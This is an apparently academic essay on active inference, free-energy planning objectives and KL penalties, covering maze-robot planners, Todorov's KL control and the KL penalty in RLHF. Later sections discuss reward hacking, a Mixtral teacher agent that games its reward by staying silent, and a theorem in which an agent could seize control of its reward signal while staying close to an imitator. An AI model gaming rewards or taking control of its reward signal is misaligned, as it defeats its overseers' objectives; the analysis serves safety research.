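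The complexity term penalises rare events and rare choices in the same way. The goal error doesn't stop the plan from assuming luck either, because with full arrival weight, improving just two pixels from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the error by 2.77, which is more than the penalty for the assumed luck. Changing $\beta$ would not alter the ranking of the two routes, since it scales both penalties. A designer could instead split $z$ into a part for the robot's choices and a part for chance, and keep the second part at its prior during planning. Replanning also limits the damage, because once the cameras show a closed door, the plan has to fit that image. The problem was unlikely to appear in the 2021 arena, since its camera images depend only on where the robot is.

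### Expected free energy and a fixed goal

Expected free energy scores an action sequence before the agent knows what it will observe. In its general form it has two parts:

$$G(u)=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid u)}\big[\ln\tilde p(x)\big]}_{\text{missing preferred observations}}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(x\mid u)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid x,u)\,\|\,q(s\mid u)\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

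Here $q(s\mid u)$ is what the agent expects the hidden state to be after carrying out $u$, and $q(s\mid x,u)$ is what it would believe about that state after also observing $x$. The second part is large if the observation would greatly change the agent's belief. It has a minus sign, so an agent that minimises $G$ seeks out such observations.

The maze robot instead minimises free energy with respect to a fixed desired observation, which in its shortest form is

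$$F=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\ln p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)]$$

This formula does not average over possible observations, and its divergence term has a plus sign. Suppose an agent in a T-maze doesn't know which arm holds the reward, but can find out by visiting a cue. It gives each arm a probability of 0.5 before the visit and is certain afterwards. The divergence between these beliefs is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. This information lowers the expected free energy of visiting the cue by 0.693, as much as doubling the preferred probability of what the agent will see. In the maze robot's objective, with $\beta = 1$, moving $z$ from an even split to certainty instead adds 0.693 to the quantity the robot minimises.

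The literature often blurs the distinction between variational free energy and expected free energy, as the paper on T-GLean does, because they have similar names, come from the same theory and contain nearly the same symbols. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*. Variational free energy is used to fit beliefs to past observations, while expected free energy determines how probable each course of action is before the agent chooses. They also divide information gain into what an observation reveals about the current state and what it reveals about the lasting rules of the world, and call the second kind novelty.

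### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference have often presented curiosity as a consequence of minimising free energy. They usually argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect itself to go on doing so, or it would be a different kind of agent. Because the future is uncertain, it must therefore choose the actions that minimise the expected value of free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept most of this argument but deny that the quantity called expected free energy is the expected value of free energy.

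They extend variational free energy into the future as directly as they can. The result should still compare a posterior with a generative model, and it should still be an upper bound on surprise. They call it the free energy of the future:

$$F_{\text{future}}(u)=\mathbb{E}_{q(x,s\mid u)}\big[\ln q(s\mid x)-\ln\tilde p(x,s)\big]$$

$$G(u)=\mathbb{E}_{q(x,s\mid u)}\big[\ln q(s\mid u)-\ln\tilde p(x,s)\big]$$

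The formulas differ in one place. The free energy of the future contains the belief after the observation, and expected free energy contains the belief before it. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G(u)=F_{\text{future}}(u)-\text{expected information gain}$$

So the agent seeks information because $G$ subtracts an extra term, the expected information gain. This subtraction also means that $G$ is no longer an upper bound on the expected surprise. Suppose the expected surprise is 1 and the agent expects to gain 0.693 of information. If its inference is accurate, $G$ is 0.307, which is below the expected surprise. The agent can lower $G$ further by learning more, without making its preferred observations more likely.

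Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. When they split it into accuracy and complexity, the complexity part is the expected information gain with a plus sign. Looking at the cue would then add a penalty of 0.693. This split assumes that the goal is part of the likelihood, $\tilde p(x\mid s)$. Active inference more often expresses goals as a prior over observations, $\tilde p(x)$, and the information terms then cancel, leaving only the expected surprise. Such an agent is indifferent to information for its own sake. The main point holds in both cases, because the bonus has to come from somewhere other than the bound.

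They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it desires. It keeps the same information bonus and reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so one formula can cover both perception and planning. It also attracts the agent to states whose observations are hard to predict, whereas the usual form of expected free energy steers it away from such ambiguous states. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge's thesis, generalises the result: information-seeking emerges only if the objective is to match a whole distribution, rather than just to maximise the evidence for a model.

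| Objective | Observation in the formula | Effect of expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy with a desired observation | the goal picture | no bonus; departures from the prior cost extra |
| Free energy of the future | average over predictions | a cost or no effect, depending on how the goal enters |
| Expected free energy | average over predictions | a bonus |
| Free energy of the expected future | average over predictions | a bonus |

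*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by Friston and colleagues, derives expected free energy differently, as the quantity that determines the most likely path of a system that acts on its surroundings, by analogy with paths of least action in physics. If that derivation holds, expected free energy doesn't need to be a bound on surprise. Millidge and colleagues had already considered an earlier physical argument that starts from a different quantity, the Gibbs free energy, and replied that one must then explain why an agent should minimise that. The dispute has little bearing on whether the objective is useful, but it matters for the claim that curiosity follows from the theory without an extra assumption, and on that claim Millidge and colleagues have the stronger argument.

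### Epistemic priors and the planning correction

In 2025, researchers in Eindhoven proposed a way to get expected free energy out of variational free energy after all, and in 2026 they published a refined version. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add three "epistemic priors" to the generative model. One makes an action sequence more probable if it leaves many future states open. Another favours states whose observations are predictable. The last favours observations that reveal a lot about $\theta$, the unknown but lasting facts of the environment, such as which arm holds the reward. With these priors in place,

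$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_{q(u)}[G(u)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]+\text{constant}$$

Minimising an ordinary variational free energy therefore lowers expected free energy, along with a complexity term that penalises departures from the model's predictions. This lets an agent plan with standard inference software instead of a special search. But Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors so that this equation would hold, and the priors depend on $q$, the distribution that the agent is trying to find. The result shows that a free-energy minimiser can be curious if someone builds curiosity into its model. It doesn't resolve the objection that free energy alone gives an agent no reason to be curious.

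Their second result is that, when planning over several steps, plain inference scores the first action as if later actions would be partly random. Suppose one of four actions in the next room gives a reward of 2 and the others give nothing. An agent that will choose the best action there should value the room at 2. Plain inference, with equal prior probabilities for the four actions, values it at $\ln((e^2+3)/4)$, or about 0.95, and these underestimates add up over a long plan.

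Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, showed that different kinds of inference correspond to different weights on entropy terms, that planning has its own set of weights, and that the kinds of inference previously used for planning work well only where there is little randomness. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) restates their correction in the language of free energy. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, combine it with the epistemic priors, which they rewrite as entropies ($\mathbb{H}$):

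$$F+\sum_t\underbrace{\mathbb{H}[q(u_t\mid s_{t-1})]}_{\text{planning correction}}+\sum_t\underbrace{\Big(2\,\mathbb{H}[q(x_t\mid s_t,\theta)]-\mathbb{H}[q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},u_t)]-\mathbb{H}[q(x_t\mid s_t)]\Big)}_{\text{epistemic corrections}}$$

The planning correction turns inference into policy optimisation by cancelling the bonus that free energy gives to random actions, so the agent settles on the best action in each state. One of the two copies of $\mathbb{H}[q(x_t\mid s_t,\theta)]$ penalises ambiguous observations, and the other combines with the last term to reward novelty.

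The planning correction only partly prevents an agent from counting on luck, though Nuijten and colleagues also present it as a cure for this. If $q$ can change the odds of winning, the corrected objective still scores the gamble above at 2.76 and the certain reward at 2. The objective equals expected reward only if $q$ keeps the odds at the model's values, as Levine's remedy requires.

### What the corrections do in small worlds

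Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested their priors in three environments. The T-maze has a cue that reveals which arm holds the reward. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent can drop into a safe sink for a reward of 0.33 or try one of two other locations, where the right one gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives -1. A cue reveals the right location but then sends the agent to a random place, so the agent has to react to where it lands. In DoorKey, the agent sees only the nine squares around it and must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They ran 200 episodes in each maze and 100 in DoorKey.

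| Planner | T-maze: success | Reactivity Maze: success | Reactivity Maze: mean reward | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 48% | 0% | 0.33 | 4% |
| With planning correction | 52% | 17% | 0.18 | 89% |
| With epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | 0.56 | not run |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 | not run |

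In both mazes, the planner with epistemic priors visited the cue in every episode, and the planners in the first two rows never did. The standard scheme, which compares fixed action sequences, visited it in only 66% of the Reactivity Maze episodes, because its plans did not account for how it would later react to what it learned. In DoorKey, the epistemic priors did not raise the success rate, and the agent with them took slightly longer on average, 30.7 steps against 27.3. The agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it has no cue to seek out. The version with epistemic priors, as Nuijten and colleagues define it, does not contain the planning correction, yet it did as well as the version that does. This counts against their conclusion, drawn from plain inference's 4% success rate, that planning in DoorKey requires the correction.

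The corrected planner is supposed to maximise expected reward, but it earned only 0.18 in the Reactivity Maze. Without the cue, a guess between the two locations is worth zero on average, so a reward maximiser should always take the sink, which is worth 0.33. This planner stayed out of the sink in 36% of episodes. The guess is worth 0.43 if scored by $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^r]$, which is more than the sink, so the correction may have left some optimism about chance outcomes, or the optimisation may have been imperfect.

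The second paper tested the combined objective in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each planner. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes and can switch on a scanner that sharpens all its later observations. In RockSample, it can check three rocks from a distance, collect the good ones and leave by an exit that gives a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and each scan sharpens only one observation.

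| Planner | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: mean reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and state-entropy term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier scheme without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

A planner needed the novelty term in RockSample, because a check there improves only one reading and is useful only for what it reveals about the rock. The full planner collected 98.7% of the good rocks, while all the others went straight to the exit. A planner didn't need the novelty term in Frozen Lake, because the scanner makes every later observation less ambiguous.

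Nuijten and colleagues report that the full planner beats versions that lack either the planning correction or the epistemic ones. Their data support this only for the epistemic corrections. The only version without the planning correction is plain inference, which also lacks the epistemic corrections, so the runs don't show how much the full planner would lose if only the planning correction were removed. Adding just the planning correction to plain inference gains 2.6 percentage points in Frozen Lake, which is within the margin of error, and 4.3 in Wumpus World.

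### Is the difference only notation?

There is a good case that active inference amounts to maximising reward. Any reward can be turned into a preference by taking its exponential, and any preference into a reward by taking its logarithm. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) accordingly equates the goal part of expected free energy with expected reward and describes active inference as a generalisation of reinforcement learning. Active inference usually expresses a goal as a prior over observations, whereas control as inference uses a separate success variable. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues moved the goal from the prior to the likelihood, which made the two objectives identical for a fully observed world. The usual version of active inference still differs by including information gain,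 but reinforcement learners can include it too, as a bonus added to the reward.

Friston and colleagues reply that such a bonus is not a reward in the ordinary sense. How much an agent learns from an observation depends on what it already believes, so the same state can become less informative over time, and no value function of states can capture this. They add that an agent can't learn curiosity as a fixed response to observations, because the right response changes as it learns.

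This is correct about states, but a reward maximiser can assign values to beliefs instead. RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Smith and Simmons about a solver that does this. Suppose a good rock gives a reward of 5, a bad one gives −10, and half of them are good. Collecting a rock blindly gives −2.5 on average. With a perfectly reliable check, the agent collects only good rocks and averages 2.5. A reward maximiser that plans over its beliefs will therefore check the rock without any curiosity bonus. The planners in the grid-world tests walked to the exit because they could not plan this way, so their failure is not evidence against maximising reward.

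The two agents differ in how they treat information that has no effect on reward. Suppose a detour scores 0.5 lower on preference but would reveal which of two equally likely colours a ceiling is. Expected free energy credits the detour with 0.693 for the information, so the agent takes it. A reward maximiser does not, however well it plans over beliefs. Such detours become less attractive as the agent's preferences sharpen, and in the limit that Da Costa and colleagues study, information only breaks ties. A reinforcement learner can still imitate the curious agent if it is rewarded for gaining information. But "reward" then means whatever the agent maximises rather than a number from the environment, and every agent that optimises anything is a reward maximiser in that sense.

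The argument that active inference is reward maximisation in different notation is stronger for a planner with a fixed desired observation, because its objective has no information bonus. Its goal error translates into a reward, and its complexity term resembles KL-regularised control, in which a reward maximiser is penalised for departing from a default policy. The treatment of chance is harder to translate. With the dynamics held fixed, KL-regularised control penalises only unusual actions, whereas the search over $z$ also penalises unusual events and lets the robot plan as if accepting the penalty would make them happen.

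## Derivations of what the complexity term constrains

The complexity term penalises values of $z$ that depart from habit. In 2023, Han and colleagues described it as a constraint on planning and expected it to keep the maze robot from inappropriate actions such as hitting a wall. Whether it can do so depends on the best plan, for which there is an exact formula.

### Habit reweighted by the goal

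The planner minimises

$$F[q]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]$$

If $q$ can be any distribution, the minimum is at

$$q^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(z)\,p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)^{1/\beta},\qquad Z=\int p(z)\,p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)^{1/\beta}\,dz$$

To check this, solve the formula for $\ln p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)$ and substitute the result into $F$. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

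$$F[q]=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,q^*]-\beta\ln Z$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for reinforcement learners, with a reward in place of the log-probability of the goal.

The best plan is therefore the habitual prior, reweighted by how well each $z$ predicts the goal. When $\beta$ is 1, this is Bayes' rule. A $\beta$ of 0.5 has the same effect as seeing the evidence twice. In the simplified maze, left and right have equal prior probability and predict the left-exit view with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The plan then gives left a probability of 0.8 when $\beta$ is 1, 0.94 when it is 0.5, and 0.67 when it is 2.

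If habit gives some $z$ a probability of zero, the plan does too, however well that $z$ predicts the goal and however small $\beta$ is. If the probability is small but not zero, evidence favouring that $z$ can outweigh habit when $\beta$ is small enough. Suppose habit gives left a probability of 0.1%. When $\beta$ is 1, the evidence multiplies the odds of left by 4, and the plan gives left a probability of 0.4%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the evidence multiplies the odds by $4^{10}$, about a million, and the probability rises to 99.9%.

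The maze robots' priors are bell curves, which are never exactly zero, so this absolute limit doesn't apply to their $z$. The policy network limits them instead, because no plan can use a movement that no $z$ produces. Han and colleagues compare this limit to a player's difficulty in deliberately losing to a weaker opponent, and suggest further learning or a search over raw movements for such cases. Language models have a similar limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that they rarely give a single word fragment zero probability but can make a whole sequence extremely unlikely. A search that tries a few hundred candidates may never find an option that rare.

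### A goal at position 4

A one-dimensional example shows how $\beta$ and the precision of the habit trade off. For two bell curves, the complexity is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]=\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q}+\frac{(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2+\sigma_q^2}{2\sigma_p^2}-\frac12$$

Let the prior have mean 0 and variance $\sigma_p^2$. The world model predicts that the robot will end up at position $2z$, give or take noise with variance 1, and the goal is position 4. Apart from a constant, the free energy is

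$$\tfrac12(4-2\mu_q)^2+2\sigma_q^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]$$

Setting its slopes to zero gives

$$\mu_q=\frac{8}{4+\beta/\sigma_p^2},\qquad \sigma_q^2=\frac{\beta}{4+\beta/\sigma_p^2}$$

The predicted position is $2\mu_q$. Complexity is in nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.

| Prior variance | $\beta$ | Predicted position | Standard deviation of $z$ in the plan | Complexity (nats) |
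|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.90 | 0.16 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.20 | 0.45 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.96 |

A precise habit resists the goal more than a vague one. The predicted position depends only on $\beta/\sigma_p^2$, so reducing the prior variance from 1 to 0.04 has the same effect on it as raising $\beta$ from 1 to 25. So $\beta$ alone doesn't determine how strongly habit holds an agent back. In the 2024 robot, where a network computes the prior, practice can strengthen habit's hold without changing $\beta$.

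The number of readings in the goal also matters. If the goal had 3,072 independent readings of the position, one for each number in a camera image, the predicted position would still be 3.97 with $\beta$ at 100 and a prior variance of 1. Pixels carry much less information about $z$ than independent readings would, but the calculation shows why a large weight does not necessarily mean a strong habit. Han and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100 in 2023 and to 0.1 in 2024, but these values cannot be compared without knowing the widths of the priors and the scale of the goal errors.

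The example also sets no limit on how far the plan can depart from habit. If the goal is at 40 instead of 4, the plan with $\beta=1$ and a prior variance of 1 has a predicted position of 32 and a complexity of 128 nats.

### The same term in training

In training, the complexity term has a second use, because it links the performance of habitual behaviour to that of behaviour based on the posterior. Let $a^*$ be the best movement and $P(a^*\mid z)$ the probability that the policy network makes it. Habit's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a $z$ drawn from the prior leads to $a^*$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ and applying Jensen's inequality, as in the derivation of free energy, gives

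$$-\ln\int p(z)\,P(a^*\mid z)\,dz\;\le\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln P(a^*\mid z)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p]$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the policy loss under the posterior and the complexity term. Han and colleagues conclude that training the posterior's movements also improves the habitual ones.

Suppose that left and right are equally probable under habit, and that the policy network makes the best movement with probability 0.9 if $z$ is left and 0.1 if it is right. Habit's loss is then 0.693. A posterior that is certain of left has a policy loss of 0.105 and a complexity of 0.693, so the bound is 0.799. If training changes the probability of left to 0.9 in the posterior and 0.48 in the prior, the bound falls to 0.726, but habit's loss rises to 0.726. Lowering the bound therefore doesn't guarantee better habits at every update, although habit's loss can never exceed the bound.

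The robots' training also departs from the derivation. Their policy loss comes from a reinforcement-learning algorithm that favours high estimated reward and some randomness, rather than from the log-probability of a known best movement. The inequality also requires complexity to have at least as much weight as the policy loss. The 2023 weights met this condition, at 100 for complexity and 30 for the policy loss, but the 2024 weights of 0.1 and 100,000 did not. With the 2024 weights, the posterior that is certain of left would have a total of about 0.105 per unit of policy-loss weight. This is below habit's loss of 0.693, so the total no longer bounds habit's loss.

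Habits can still improve in the 2024 robot for a simpler reason. The prior appears only in the complexity term of the training loss, so training only moves it closer to the posteriors. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) describes this as supervised learning, in which a "default or habitual policy" learns to predict what the agent does. If the prior doesn't receive the goal as input, it can at best learn an average over goals. If it did receive the goal and had enough capacity, it would copy the agent, and the complexity term would no longer constrain anything.

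A prior that averages over different posteriors can put much of its probability where none of them do. If the posteriors for going left and right have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1, the single Gaussian that best fits both has mean 0 and variance 1.01. Many of its draws fall between the two posteriors, where the policy network has had little training. The robots' memory reduces this problem, because the prior can narrow around one side once a few steps have committed the robot to it.

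Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making*, used the training role on its own, to turn a slow planner into a fast habit. Their posterior network sees the state and the planner's action, while the prior network sees only the state. If the complexity weight is too small, the two distributions stay apart. If it is too large, the posterior loses the information needed to reproduce the planner's action. They therefore adjust the weight during training to keep the divergence near a target. (The printed rule has the wrong sign if it is minimised like the other losses, since it would then lower the weight when the divergence is too high.)

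### A price rather than a ceiling

A small divergence in $z$ would be worth little if it allowed very different movements. Tirumala and colleagues studied agents in which a high-level controller picks $z$ and a low-level controller turns it into an action $a$. The divergences obey

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(a)\,\|\,p(a)]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)]+\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(a\mid z)\,\|\,p(a\mid z)]$$

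The last term is zero when habit and plan share the low-level controller. The maze robots use the same policy network for both, so from the same memory, their goal-directed movements differ from their habitual ones by at most the divergence in $z$. The same bound applies to the consequences of those movements, such as collisions, because the maze responds to a movement in the same way whatever produced it.

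It still allows a great deal. Let $h$ be the probability of an event under habit and $g$ its probability under the plan. If the total divergence is $D$, then

$$g\ln\frac{g}{h}+(1-g)\ln\frac{1-g}{1-h}\;\le\;D$$

Suppose the habitual robot hits a wall on one trial in a thousand. A plan with a divergence of 2 nats can hit a wall on 39% of trials, and even one with a divergence of 0.1 nats can do so on 4%. A plan that is certain to hit a wall has a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

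A plan gets near these limits only if collisions help it match the goal picture. If they make no difference to the match, the reweighting formula leaves their probability at 0.001. But suppose scraping along a wall brings the robot to the exit sooner, which improves the predicted picture. Raising one predicted colour value from 0.2 to 0.8, where the goal picture has 1, multiplies the probability of the goal by 4. Five such improvements multiply the odds of a collision by 1,024 when $\beta$ is 1, and the plan then hits a wall on about half of all trials.

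The shared policy network offers better protection against collisions. If no value of $z$ makes the agent hit a wall more than once in a thousand trials, no plan can exceed that rate, whatever $\beta$ is. Reinforcement learning trained the network to avoid walls, and this training probably accounts for most of the safe movement that Han and colleagues attribute to the complexity term.

The inequality also assumes that the robot samples $z$ from its plan. For example, a narrow range of values around $z=2$ might lead to a collision and have a habitual probability of 0.001. A plan with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has a complexity of 2 nats, and its samples fall in that range less than 1% of the time. A robot that always acts on the plan's mean would collide every time, even though the computed complexity is the same.

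Staying close to a habit also preserves its faults. If a robot acting from habit hits a wall on 30% of trials, it must still hit one on at least 11% under any plan within 0.1 nats of that habit. Eliminating collisions would take 0.36 nats. The complexity term penalises this improvement as much as an equally large change for the worse.

### KL control

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, based a theory of control on the same penalty. His agent doesn't choose from a list of actions such as "go left". It sets the probabilities $u(s'\mid s)$ of moving from state $s$ to each next state $s'$. At each step it pays a cost for being in $s$, plus the divergence of $u$ from the passive dynamics $p(s'\mid s)$, which describe how the system moves without control. If $v(s')$ is the lowest expected total cost from $s'$ onwards, the best choice is

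$$u^*(s'\mid s)=\frac{p(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')}}{\sum_{s''}p(s''\mid s)\,e^{-v(s'')}}$$

The optimal behaviour is again the default behaviour, reweighted by how desirable each outcome is. In Todorov's simplest example, the agent can bias a fair coin, where heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0. The optimal probability of heads is 0.27. Always getting tails would avoid the expected cost of 0.27, but it would raise the divergence from 0.11 to 0.69.

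Todorov forbids any transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, and counts this as a benefit because it stops the agent from jumping straight to a goal or doing something physically impossible. Improbable transitions are allowed but penalised, including those that depend on luck, as in the maze robots' search. When the agent can only push a noisy system, the divergence becomes the squared size of the push divided by twice the noise variance. The 2023 maze robot's penalty of $\mu^2/2$ has the same form.

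A strong enough goal can almost eliminate the influence of the default behaviour. Todorov computed shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, with a random walk as the passive dynamics. He applied a penalty of 40 for every step spent away from the destination, which is equivalent to using a small $\beta$. The computed lengths were slightly too long, but rounding them down gave the exact length of every path. Although a random walk is a very poor way to cross the internet, it did no harm as a default because it gives every link some probability.

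In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) use Todorov's mathematics as a model of the brain, with a default policy in place of the passive dynamics. The penalty for departing from this default reduces the computation needed for planning, because the agent can store a map of where the default policy leads and reuse it when the goal changes. In simulated decision trees seven levels deep, the model found nearly optimal paths even with a random default policy. The penalty also biases the agent mildly towards the default, which Piray and Daw use to explain lapses such as reading a word aloud when the task is to name the colour of its ink.

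### The KL penalty in language models

Developers of language models use the same penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model first learns to predict which of two texts people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce texts with high predicted rewards. Given only this reward, the best possible model would produce the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual remedy, which is to maximise

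$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and $x$ is a whole text. The optimum is $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, which is the planner's formula with a reward in place of $\ln p(x_{\text{goal}}\mid z)$. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method is really Bayesian inference with $\pi_0$ as the prior, and name active inference as a related framework.

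The paper also describes a way to impose an absolute prohibition. To ban swearing, one multiplies $\pi_0(x)$ by 0 if the text contains a swear word and by 1 if it doesn't. (The paper accidentally swaps the 0 and the 1.) The designer of a maze robot could likewise rule out every plan with a predicted collision, though this would work only as well as the world model predicts collisions.

In language models, the penalty mainly guards against reward hacking, in which a model finds texts that score highly without being good. It does not correct errors in the reward when comparing texts to which the original model assigns equal probability. *GARDO* (2025), on image generators, shows that the reward alone determines the relative probabilities of such outputs. The planners have the same weakness when two places look alike, as they did to Tani's 1996 robot, and a habitual prior helps only if it favours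 the right place.

Experiments on the penalty have had mixed results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given divergence. The penalty produced more predicted reward for the same divergence, but no more true reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model, but the language model did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to give low scores to unfamiliar texts. This suggests that the penalty compensates for a reward that is unreliable on unfamiliar texts, and worsens performance when the reward is sound. Some developers now leave the penalty out, including those of the GLM-4.5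 and Olmo models, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

How well the penalty works also depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Suppose the reward exceeds its true value by a million or more with probability $10^{-12}$. A model that produces such texts one time in a thousand gains at least 1,000 in average reward for a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The problem disappears when the errors are light-tailed, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed.

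A planner with a goal picture avoids this failure because its counterpart to the reward, the log-probability of the picture, can't exceed zero when the model treats each pixel value as a probability. Errors in the world model can therefore make a bad plan score as well as a perfect match, but no better. With thousands of pixel values, however, a perfect match can still outweigh a large complexity penalty.

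### Staying close to a learned imitator

The penalty keeps an agent close to a reference model, which is useful only if the reference is safe to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a reference that is an imitator, trained to predict what trusted people do. They begin by noting that this training makes the people's KL divergence from the imitator small, but does not limit how far an agent close to the imitator can diverge from the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

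The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the people will maximise the agent's reward. Data from before the event doesn't change the relative weights of the two, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first's. An agent can therefore switch to near-maximal reward after the event while diverging from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats over its whole remaining lifetime.

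More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The result matters if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can obtain it only by taking control of the reward signal, and if the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

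Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic rater. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. They first tried a fixed penalty for each token (word fragment). Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network whose total divergence from the reference could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

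With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. The 10-nat agents did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% with the 20-nat agents. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often, even though the divergence per token was lower.

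With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does only once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,026 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, and infer that Mixtral assigns too high a probability to such simple behaviour. But they didn't measure how often teachers do this, and transcripts with blank turns may be more common on the web than silent teachers are in classrooms. The experiment also had only seven training runs, and they discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It provides good evidence that an agent can turn a modest divergence into a lasting change of behaviour, but it didn't test whether strategies that maximise reward tend to be simple, which the theorem requires.

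Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true description of the people is among those hypotheses, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a large model.

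### Which assumptions carry over to the planners

The arithmetic of rare events applies to any KL penalty, including the complexity term. GLean and T-GLean, which learn their habits from example trajectories, also resemble Cohen and colleagues' imitator. Their Gaussian priors give some probability to values of $z$ that no example used, and a planner can select those values if they improve the match with the goal.

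Whether continuing an unusual behaviour adds little to the complexity term depends on the prior. The 2021 robot's prior depends on memory, so it may come to assign a high probability to an unusual pattern once a plan has entered that pattern, as Mixtral did with silence. The 2023 robot's prior is the same at every step, so each unusual $z$ adds as much to the term as the last.

The theorem applies poorly to these planners. It requires an imitator that never discards a computable hypothesis, whereas the planners use small networks with 2 to 12 latent dimensions per step. Fine-tuning can also raise the probability of any text that the original model could produce, while a planner leaves its policy network unchanged and can only choose among the movements that network produces. And when the goal is a picture of the left exit, the robot has no reason to seek control over anything beyond reaching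 that view.

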